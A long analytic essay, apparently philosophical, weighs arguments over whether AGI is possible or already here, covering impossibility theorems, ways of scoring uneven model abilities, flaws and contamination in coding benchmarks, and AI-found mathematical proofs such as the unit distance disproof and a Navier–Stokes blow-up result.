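Children are also a problem for the broad reading of the theorem. They learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, and if thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, a child's brain does this by some computational method. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children are born with a great deal of help, and that they act and get corrected instead of only observing samples. Both points are true, but the first means that a suitable starting point makes human behaviour learnable, and the theorem doesn't show that engineers can't find one. It may be extremely hard to find, and Guerzhoy accepts that we might never find it.

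Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Such impossibility proofs depend on assumptions like P ≠ NP, which says roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Most experts believe this, but it is unproved. If evolution, a physical process, produced creatures that use language, and producing them is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth.

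The argument from evolution seems hasty. Evolution had billions of years and an entire planet, and it didn't learn from samples of human behaviour, so Dr. Ingenia's problem is a different one. Intractability also concerns how difficulty grows with problem size, and a single large problem can still be solvable with enormous resources. The argument works better against the general claim that only astronomical luck could produce a human-like mind.

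The theorem is still used despite the criticism. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper, has since published Guerzhoy's reply to it. But *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article in another journal, treats the result as established and adds that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. The published argument gives that prediction no mathematical support. The complaint about inevitability still stands, because a flaw in a proof of impossibility doesn't show that anyone will succeed.

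### What each argument would rule out

Not all impossibility arguments, therefore, depend on demanding exact emulation. Those of Lucas and Penrose do, if "exact" refers to the statements the machine prints and not to how it arrives at them. Where the other arguments fail, they fail for different reasons. Dreyfus doesn't show that competence requires human needs, and van Rooij and colleagues don't show that their hard distributions resemble human behaviour.

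Guerzhoy finds that many sceptical arguments about language models are claims about what a machine can learn from a feasible amount of data, even when they sound like claims about what it could ever compute. Landgrebe and Smith's point about unrepresentative training data seems to be another such claim. Claims of this kind can count against the possibility of a machine that only has to perform well, but they need evidence about the particular things people want the machine to learn.

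The last column of the table assumes that each argument succeeds on its own terms.

| Argument | What the machine must reproduce | How exactly | Would it rule out a machine that merely performs as well as people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | The statements of arithmetic that a sound human can see to be true | Perfectly, since one missing statement is enough to fail | No, unless the task depends on such a statement |
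| Dreyfus | The significance that things have for people, through a model of a body and needs like ours | Closely, but not perfectly | Only if competence requires finding the same things significant |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Behaviour that a human might display | Slightly better than chance | Usually, if the machine learns only from samples of behaviour |
| Landgrebe and Smith | The system that produces human intelligence, by means of a predictive model | Well enough for the machine to cope | Yes, because they say there is no other way to build one |
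| Searle | The brain's power to cause understanding | An equal power, by any mechanism that has it | No, since he grants that the answers could be perfect |

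## Whether uneven abilities amount to general intelligence

Most of the impossibility arguments treat AGI as something a machine either achieves or doesn't. Existing machines are hard to classify this way, because they do some things better than any person and other things hardly at all. Whether such a machine is generally intelligent depends on what it can do and on how we combine its abilities into an overall judgment.

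### One machine and three rules

Suppose we divide intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities and score each from 0 to 100, where 100 is human level. One machine scores 100 on eight of them, 50 on a ninth and 0 on the tenth. Another scores 75 on all ten.

| Rule | Uneven machine | Even machine |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 75% |
| Share of abilities at human level | 80% | 0% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 75% |

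If an AGI must average at least 80 percent, only the uneven machine is an AGI. If it must score at least 70 percent on every ability, only the even machine is.

The better rule depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. A firm might prefer the uneven machine if it can give a person the work the machine can't do. Someone who has to leave a machine unsupervised for a month would probably prefer the even one, as long as 75 percent is good enough.

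The cap of 100 on each score also matters. Without it, a pocket calculator that scored 1,000 on arithmetic and 0 on the other nine abilities would average 100.

The three rules always agree if the pass mark is 100 percent, because no score can exceed 100 and so the average can reach 100 only if every ability does. The choice of rule then affects only how close to AGI a failing machine seems to be.

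### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores real models in much this way. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The ten abilities it tests come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental test scores tend to go together. Each ability is worth 10 percentage points, and a machine needs all 100 to be an AGI.

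| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
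| Long-term memory storage | Name a person you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gets full marks on only two of the ten abilities, so it scores 20 percent by the second rule and zero by the third.

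It scores zero on storing new long-term memories. The tests include summarising the end of a novel draft that the user shared yesterday and applying a formatting rule from earlier in the week. Developers can partly make up for this weakness by putting a lot of old material into the model's context window, the text it can consider at once, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality.

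Part of this complaint is about performance, since long contexts take a lot of computation and work poorly for tasks that depend on weeks of experience. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to know whether machines have people's underlying abilities, not just whether they can get results by compensating for missing ones. This is closer to a process standard. A forgetful bookkeeper who keeps excellent notes would do badly on a memory test but might still satisfy her employer.

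Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total score could be misleading, because a machine could score 90 percent overall but have a kind of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which is a reason to look at the lowest score rather than the average.

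Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise based on the generalized mean of the scores s₁ to sₙ:

Mₚ = ((1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

When p is 1, Mₚ is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and Mₚ approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7 percent for GPT-4 and 24 percent for GPT-5. The uneven machine would get about 35 percent and the even one 75 percent.

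Some of these means don't work with zeros, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. That number is arbitrary, but it affects the result. If one score in ten is zero, making the replacement a thousand times larger doubles the geometric mean (Mₚ at p = 0).

The weights are also open to dispute. Aguilera Briones points out that the list of abilities comes from the psychological theory, but people have to decide how to weight the abilities and combine the scores. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. On that measure, a chatbot with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get 50 percent.

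Hendrycks and colleagues list scores on their website only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses their 2025 figures. GPT-5's score of 57 percent is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Google DeepMind's profiles

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes scoring each system separately on ten faculties instead of giving it one total score. The faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Examiners would give the system and a large sample of people the same private tasks, which the system hadn't seen before, under the same conditions. They would then record what percentage of those people the system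 beat on each faculty.

So far, the framework includes profiles only of hypothetical systems. Good tests are also scarce for several faculties, including learning and metacognition.

One of the hypothetical systems beats the median person on all ten faculties, which few people could do. If the faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. They are related, so the proportion is probably higher, but it can't be more than half. Under the framework, a system below the median on even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses. By that standard, at least half of all people have them too.

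DeepMind's researchers want to judge what a system accomplishes, not how, and to test it together with its built-in tools. A machine that remembered yesterday's conversation by searching its own notes could therefore do well on a memory test. The researchers admit this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

### A general factor in test scores

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in another sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single factor, g, explained why. In studies of people, one such factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores.

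In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looks for a similar factor in AI by treating language models as the test-takers. The data cover 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the scores are missing. Krakauer uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation among models.

Nineteen models had scores on all five core tests, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. One weighted sum of the scores captured 90 percent of the variation among the models, much more than such a sum captures among people. On a set of four tests, one weighted sum captured 92 percent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that newer models have become more specialised as developers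 concentrate on reasoning, but warns that four models are too few to confirm this.

The 90 percent is also less impressive than it looks. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so the scores would rise together whatever caused the improvement. The models also share much of their training data, and their developers work to improve scores on the same well-known tests.

A general factor doesn't show that any particular machine has general abilities. Suppose three machines score 10, 20 and 30 on reasoning, and 1, 2 and 3 on planning. One factor explains all the variation, but all three machines are very poor at planning. If every machine scored zero on a test, the scores wouldn't vary, so the test would drop out of the analysis. A gap like the one GPT-4 and GPT-5 share in long-term memory storage could therefore be total without affecting the factor.

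### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The AI researcher François Chollet has a more basic objection to judging intelligence by test scores. As Krakauer summarises his argument, benchmarks measure skill, and developers can raise a machine's skill with enough training data without giving it any general ability to reason. In 2019 Chollet proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system starts with, how much experience it gets, and how far the new tasks differ from what it has practised.

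Suppose a clerk and a machine are equally skilled at sorting an office's letters, each getting 90 percent right, but the clerk learnt from 20 labelled letters and the machine from 20,000. The clerk learnt far more efficiently. If the office changes its categories and receives 200 letters a day, she can learn the new system within an hour, while the machine needs 100 working days. Her advantage would be less impressive if she had used almost the same categories in her last job, because she would have started with more relevant knowledge.

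Chollet's measure doesn't require a machine to learn as people do. An examiner could apply it without looking at the machine's inner workings, by counting examples and marking answers. But she would also have to know what the machine had already seen, which is hard to find out for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

Some philosophers and scientists who think AGI has already arrived reject efficiency as a test of intelligence. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who took a single year. The two are equally good at chess, and Chollet can agree, since cases like this are why he separates skill from intelligence. But how quickly each learnt chess is useful evidence of how well they would do at a game neither has played.

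However, learning from fewer examples matters only when examples are scarce. If the office already had 20,000 letters labelled under the new categories and the machine could process them in a minute, the machine would be ready before the clerk. Needing many examples is a greater handicap in work where mistakes can do serious harm or situations rarely repeat, such as looking after a sick relative.

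### Whether a language model is narrow

Landgrebe and Smith argued in 2024 that ChatGPT is narrow AI. They compared it to translation programs, which are narrow even though they work in many languages and on many subjects. In their view, a language model is a very long equation, and its training data determine what it can do. It can respond to a very wide range of prompts, but only those related to that data, whereas a general AI could respond to novel situations.

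Being a single equation doesn't make a model narrow. We could describe everything a language model does as one task, continuing a text, just as we could describe everything a person does as moving muscles. But translating a contract, finding a bug in a program and explaining a joke are different tasks by any ordinary count. Landgrebe and Smith's point about novel situations is stronger, because evidence could disprove it.

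Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks reached the opposite conclusion in a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, arguing that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. According to Johnson's description of the comment for the University of California, they look for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance within each. They don't require perfection, mastery of every task or a human way of thinking, because people aren't perfect or good at everything, and the human brain is only one kind of mind.

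They divide the evidence into three levels:

1. **Turing-test level.** The system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation.
2. **Expert level.** It wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and is competent at creative and practical reasoning.
3. **Superhuman level.** It makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They say that the best language models have reached the first two levels and that few people reach the third. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary but think we can recognise clear cases. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however well it calculates. A machine with eight of ten abilities at human level might well pass this test, although the comment sets no such figure.

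Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that success on benchmarks doesn't show the flexibility and reliability that the term AGI originally meant. In one study they cite, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident answers.

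Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models judge sources by a different process. It is also a performance failure, because an editor deciding whether to print a story needs to know when the evidence is too weak. That makes it a better objection than one based only on the difference in process.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the known mechanism by which language models produce text already explains their behaviour, so we don't need to infer intelligence. On this view, evidence of AGI would have to be behaviour that the mechanism couldn't fully explain. This test seems to make intelligence depend on how little we know about its causes. But a woman would be no less intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained everything she did by the known workings of her neurons.

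The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, gives a better reason to treat machines and people differently. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but she would be right to look more closely if she knew that many people were making convincing imitations. Engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, so a sensible answer from one may be weaker evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a person. This justifies testing machines more carefully, though a machine that kept passing varied and difficult tests would gradually reduce this doubt.

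Another philosopher, Daniel Story, objects that Chen and colleagues use two standards. They start by describing general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Later they say it is anthropocentric to require a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could hardly move but was plainly intelligent. Story replies that their starting point was also anthropocentric. If controlling movement is one of the cognitive tasks people do, a machine without a body can't do it, however intelligent it is in other ways.

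Other writers reject the choice between the two verdicts. *Turing cycles* (2026) calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI has it in one sense but not in another. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that the models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains but lack bodies and don't keep learning from experience. Describing the models this way is more useful than calling them "general" or "narrow", because someone deciding whether to rely on a model for a year's work needs to know about its memory rather than whether it counts as an AGI.

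### Which human to compare

"Human level" might refer to different kinds of people. Hendrycks and colleagues compare machines with a well-educated adult, but many graduates would score below 100 percent on their test, because that score requires mastering everything it covers. Google DeepMind proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, while "Levels of AGI" starts from the median skilled adult.

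Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "artificial general intelligence" has no well-defined meaning because people differ so much in ability, education, culture and access to tools. These differences show that anyone who uses the term has to specify a comparison group. Once they do, they can measure whether a machine matches that group on a given set of tasks.

The choice matters most for machines with a serious gap in their abilities. A person with profound amnesia may form no lasting new memories but still hold a conversation, follow an argument and make a good joke. Most of us would call that person intelligent. A reader of Daily Nous makes this point about language models, whose failure to recall previous conversations reminds him of Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. He doesn't think such a deficit means someone lacks general intelligence.

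So a score of zero for storing new memories doesn't by itself show that a machine lacks general intelligence, unless we expect more of machines than of people. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns against assuming that a system either has a cognitive ability at human level or lacks it completely, since people also have such abilities to different degrees.

Some intelligent people can't see, others can't hear, and others never learnt to read. We could probably find an intelligent person who lacks almost any single ability on the list, but this argument doesn't show that a machine could lack all of them and still be intelligent.

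Being intelligent also differs from being able to cope. An intelligent person with profound amnesia may need help every day and would struggle to run a project that depended on last week's decisions. Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI includes machines that either are as intelligent as people or cope about as well as they do. A machine with the same memory problem might satisfy the first condition but not the second, which an employer would mostly care about.

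### General at which tasks

Majumdar also argues that no system is general in itself. A claim that it is general makes sense only relative to a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of success, and limits on resources such as time and memory. One way to express this is as an average:

G = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with τ drawn from μ

Here A is the system, τ is a task, μ is the frequency distribution of tasks, B is the resource budget, and Π is how well A does on the task within that budget.

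Suppose a machine succeeds at 99 percent of routine requests but fails at all unusual ones. It would succeed at 98.01 percent of requests in an office where 1 percent are unusual, and at 49.5 percent in an office where half are. Only people in the first office might call it a good general assistant, even though its abilities are the same in both.

Majumdar goes further and argues that an arbitrarily small change in the tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI. With a pass mark of 98 percent, the machine passes in the first office, but if unusual requests rise from 1 to 2 percent of requests, its success rate falls to 97.02 percent and it fails.

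A machine just above the pass mark for general intelligence can lose that title after a tiny change in the tasks, but this is mostly an effect of using a pass mark. The machine will still be almost as useful as before. If we score each task from 0 to 1, changing 1 percent of the tasks can't move the average by more than 0.01. The greater danger is a large change in the tasks that nobody notices until the machine starts to fail.

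If generality is relative to a set of tasks, we can ask whether people are general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that they aren't. Evolution made people good at tasks that mattered for survival, such as walking and recognising what they see. These tasks are easy for people but have been hard for machines. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computers play much better. Bats navigate by echolocation far better than people can. Goldfeder and colleagues think we feel general only because we don't notice the tasks that are beyond us.

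Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because, like a Turing machine, it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no one has unlimited time or memory, and that within those limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

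Both sides could be right, because they assume different limits on time and other resources. With unlimited paper and patience, a person could follow a chess program's instructions by hand and choose the same moves as the program. In an actual game, she would run out of time long before making her first move. We judge real machines by what they can do with limited resources, so Hassabis and Musk's idealised person is a poor standard for them.

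Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as a goal and aim for systems that can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do. They would judge such a system mainly by how quickly it learns new tasks. This goal avoids calling human abilities general, but somebody still has to decide which tasks are important.

Their argument also makes human abilities look easier to match. Landgrebe and Smith describe human intelligence as universal because people can apply it to any subject. Carlsen's results against computers show that people can apply their intelligence to a subject and still do worse at it than a machine. If people are specialists with an unusually wide range, a machine can match them without being able to do everything.

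## Whether machines can solve problems that were not in their training data

If nobody can build a machine that copes with the world about as well as people do, the machines people do build should keep failing in ways that we can observe, and Landgrebe and Smith have said what to look for. One sign would be the inability to handle novel situations that they attributed to ChatGPT in 2024. In October 2026 they described a test that would expose this weakness. Examiners would keep the test data out of training, renew them continually and make the test hard to optimise for. Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail because they can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (A token is a word or part of a word.)

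Language models routinely answer requests that are not in their training data, since people can combine words in so many ways that almost any long request is new. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that machines cannot solve problems outside their training data is therefore false if taken literally, so they must mean something more demanding than new wording. A problem might be new because nobody has found the answer yet, or because it comes from a situation so unlike earlier ones that experience is no guide. Their argument from non-ergodicity concerns the second kind, but their prediction about token sequences is broad enough to cover unsolved problems too.

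They are confident that nobody can design an evaluation that detects reliability in changing conditions without developers learning to optimise for it. But the test in their prediction would have to be such an evaluation, and if nobody can design it, no machine will ever fail it. Perhaps they mean that any fixed test eventually stops working, which would explain why they want examiners to keep renewing it.

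### The case against benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith's main example of a worn-out test is SWE-bench, which measures how well models fix software. Each problem comes from a bug report in an open-source project. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and solves the problem if its revised code passes tests it can't see. The full benchmark has 2,294 problems. OpenAI had engineers check some of them and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, the best models were scoring about 80 percent on this subset.

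OpenAI then stopped reporting the scores. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), its staff audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that used a different name would have failed.

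Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. Given only a problem's ID number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the problem and of the repair a human had written. GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could also reproduce repairs.

Seeing the answers in training raises a model's score, while tests that reject correct answers lower it. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the 500, so a model that had never seen any answers would have struggled to score above 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent. That model may have been able to solve nearly every fair problem, or it may have remembered some of the answers, and we can't tell which from the score.

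Landgrebe and Smith contrast these results with SWE-bench Pro, a later test with longer and harder problems, on which leading models at first scored about 23 percent. They say the test was built from code that isn't publicly available, and they take the gap as evidence that models struggle without familiar material, though they acknowledge that the harder problems explain some of the gap. But the 23 percent seems to come from the public part of the test. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives 23.3 percent as the starting score on the 731 public problems and reports that the best score rose to 80.3 percent within eight months.

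That rise makes the 23 percent much weaker evidence, but it isn't clean evidence of ability either. An automated review found 200 of the 731 problems broken, and experienced engineers counted 249. A model that scores 80.3 percent passes about 587 problems, but only 482 are sound by the engineers' count, so at least 105 of its passes came on broken problems. Some of those were too easy because the tests missed incomplete repairs, but the engineers considered this the main fault in only about 69 problems. In the other cases, the model presumably guessed or remembered information missing from the problem. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of this test too.

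Landgrebe and Smith find similar problems elsewhere. When researchers hid wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess the missing text, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method for detecting whether test questions have leaked into training data is consistently reliable. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see these problems as examples of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

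This is a good case against taking the scores at face value, but Landgrebe and Smith say it would be a mistake to think the audits vindicate their impossibility thesis, since a test that overstates an ability "does not show that capability is absent". They acknowledge that models make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests designed to resist leaks. In a footnote, they call language models very effective in software engineering, as long as somebody carefully reviews the output. That condition might not be much of a restriction for employers who already review their engineers' work.

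### A conjecture that turned out to be false

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid the worst faults of benchmarks. The answer can't be leaked because nobody has it yet, and a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how the prover found it. AI systems had already solved two famous unsolved problems when Landgrebe and Smith's October paper came out, but the empirical evidence they address in it consists of benchmark scores.

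In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by using a longer distance in the grid. A point in the middle of a large grid has 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If we shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, all of those pairs count. With better choices than 65, this method gives about

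n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The second term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most experts came to agree.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points, among n points in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

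The construction starts from the same grid. Mathematicians can treat its points as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems, whose members form a lattice in a space with many dimensions. The number of dimensions grows with a number f. The construction keeps the lattice points within a bounded region and then flattens them onto a plane in such a way that a great many pairs end up one unit apart. Suppose this leaves at most Aᶠ points and about Bᶠ unit distances, where A and B stay fixed as f grows. If B is greater than A, the exponent is at least about

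log B / log A

which is above 1. With A = 10 and B = 11, for example, it would be about 1.04. The hard part is to show that suitable number systems exist for larger and larger f without A and B changing, and for this the model used results from algebraic number theory.

Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, checked the proof, simplified it and added their reflections. One of them, Sawin, explains why people had missed the idea. A mathematician who tries a single larger number system gets exactly Erdős's old result, and so has no reason to think that changing the system helps. The improvement appears only with an infinite sequence of number systems. Another, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample and failed. He had thought of letting the number systems grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often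 doesn't work out.

People played a small part in finding the proof. OpenAI's staff chose the problem as one of a collection of Erdős's questions and gave it to a general-purpose model not trained specifically for mathematics. The model produced the argument in one go, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the write-up. The mathematicians contributed more afterwards. Sawin, for example, noticed that a single prime number was enough where the model had used many.

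This result is hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's description of language models as reproducing the most frequent patterns in their training texts. Those texts mostly treated the conjecture as true, so a model that followed them would have tried to prove it. The nine mathematicians saw the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working. Arul Shankar reports that the model spent a significant majority of it looking for a counterexample.

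### Ten thousand agents and a whirlpool

The second case involved far more machinery and more human direction. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, which we can set to 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity and f is any outside force. Viscosity tends to smooth out the motion. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly in three dimensions must keep doing so, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer.

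OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the answer its AI agents found in September. A fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can form a whirlpool that spirals inwards and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, each running on a model that OpenAI hadn't released. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached their proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

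OpenAI's staff steered this search at several points:

1. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, so that some looked for a proof that the motion stays smooth and others for a proof that it can break down.
2. They also set easier problems. About 100 agents spent some 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and showed that these can break down too.
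3. On seeing this, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the prize problems. They moved agents over from the others and gave them the Euler proof.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful insights and passed these on. The winning group had this help.

The agents also built on people's earlier work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. Their method needed an irregular outside force, and the remaining step was to replace it with a smooth one, as the prize problem requires.

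Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working on the same step, with help from AI models that included OpenAI's. They had proved a related result about the Euler equations, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours about them. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

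So the training data may have included useful steps, and the agents could consult a stored copy of the internet. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unverified proof of a somewhat easier version of the Navier–Stokes result. As far as anyone has reported, there was no finished answer for the agents to find.

### Whether the ideas were new as well

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a problem can remain unsolved even when all the ideas needed to solve it have been published. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI similarly says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model behind the unit distance proof "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", and that its achievement was carrying the work through to the end. Alon and colleagues trace the proof's main ideas to several earlier papers, which the model didn't properly cite.

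But this would be true of much good human mathematics. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, thinks that a team with their combined expertise would have found the counterexample if somebody had asked them to look for one and they had spent as long on it as they did reading the proof. They would have drawn on the same papers, and nobody would have said that they couldn't cope with new problems. Combining known ideas in a new way should therefore count as solving a new problem when a machine does it, as it does for people.

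The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers has a more precise way to judge how much a machine contributed, which is to ask how many hints an expert would need before she could work out the rest of the proof herself. Harder proofs need more hints. For the unit distance problem, the list might begin with "look for a counterexample" and "generalise the standard construction", and Gowers suspects it would be fairly short. He thinks an expert would have needed many more hints to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which brought several surprising ideas to a closely related problem of Erdős's.

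This suggests that Landgrebe and Smith would do better to predict that machines will find only proofs with short lists of hints. That prediction can be tested, at least roughly, and it fits their view that machines can't go far beyond what they have seen. Gowers expects otherwise. He sees no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model explores ideas less efficiently than people do, and he doesn't expect progress to level off. He also points out that proofs with long lists are very hard for people to find.

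Wood warns that a published success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI doesn't say how many of Erdős's problems its model failed to solve in the same trial. Without these figures, it is hard to know how far to trust the next proof. But one real success is enough to refute the claim that machines can't solve problems whose answers weren't in their training data.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply more strongly that mathematics is the wrong test. A proved theorem stays true, and the rules of proof don't change while somebody is using them, so mathematics isn't non-ergodic. A machine could therefore solve every open problem in mathematics and still be unable to look after children in a playground. This seems right, but Landgrebe and Smith would then have to predict only that machines fail in changing surroundings, and give up the claim that machines fail whenever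 the answer is missing from their training data.

It also leaves them with fewer ways to explain the failures they still expect. After seeing a machine disprove a conjecture that experts had believed for decades, they can't assume that the next machine to struggle in a playground is unable to solve unfamiliar problems, as they say AlphaGo is. That machine may instead have poor vision, slow hands or no memory of the previous day.

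### Driving and the demand for proof

Driving is a better example of a changing environment. Other people on the road keep doing unexpected things, and no driver has met every combination of weather, traffic and roadworks. For driving, Landgrebe and Smith demand reliability like that of a proof, while Rapaport asks only that machines have fewer serious accidents than people do.

The Navier–Stokes result illustrates why no proof could give Landgrebe and Smith the guarantee they demand. Lean can check that a whirlpool obeying the equations reaches infinite speed, but no real fluid can move infinitely fast. Real fluids consist of molecules, and the equations stop describing them before that point. The proof is certain, but it is about the equations. A proof that a car never hits anybody would likewise be about a model of the road, and could be flawless even if the model left out a child who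 runs into traffic.

Counting accidents is therefore the more sensible test, but it takes a lot of driving. Suppose people average one serious accident per million miles. If self-driving cars were no safer, they would have about a 5 percent chance of driving 3 million miles without one. So we would need at least 3 million miles with no serious accidents to be reasonably confident that the cars are safer.

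The total can also hide the problem that worries Landgrebe and Smith. Suppose these are the serious accidents per million miles:

| Conditions | People | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 1 | 0.5 |
| Confusing roadworks | 2 | 20 |

If 1 percent of the miles go through roadworks, people have about 1.01 accidents per million miles and the cars have about 0.70. If 5 percent go through them, people have 1.05 and the cars have about 1.48. The cars are safer than people only when roadworks make up less than about 2.7 percent of the miles.

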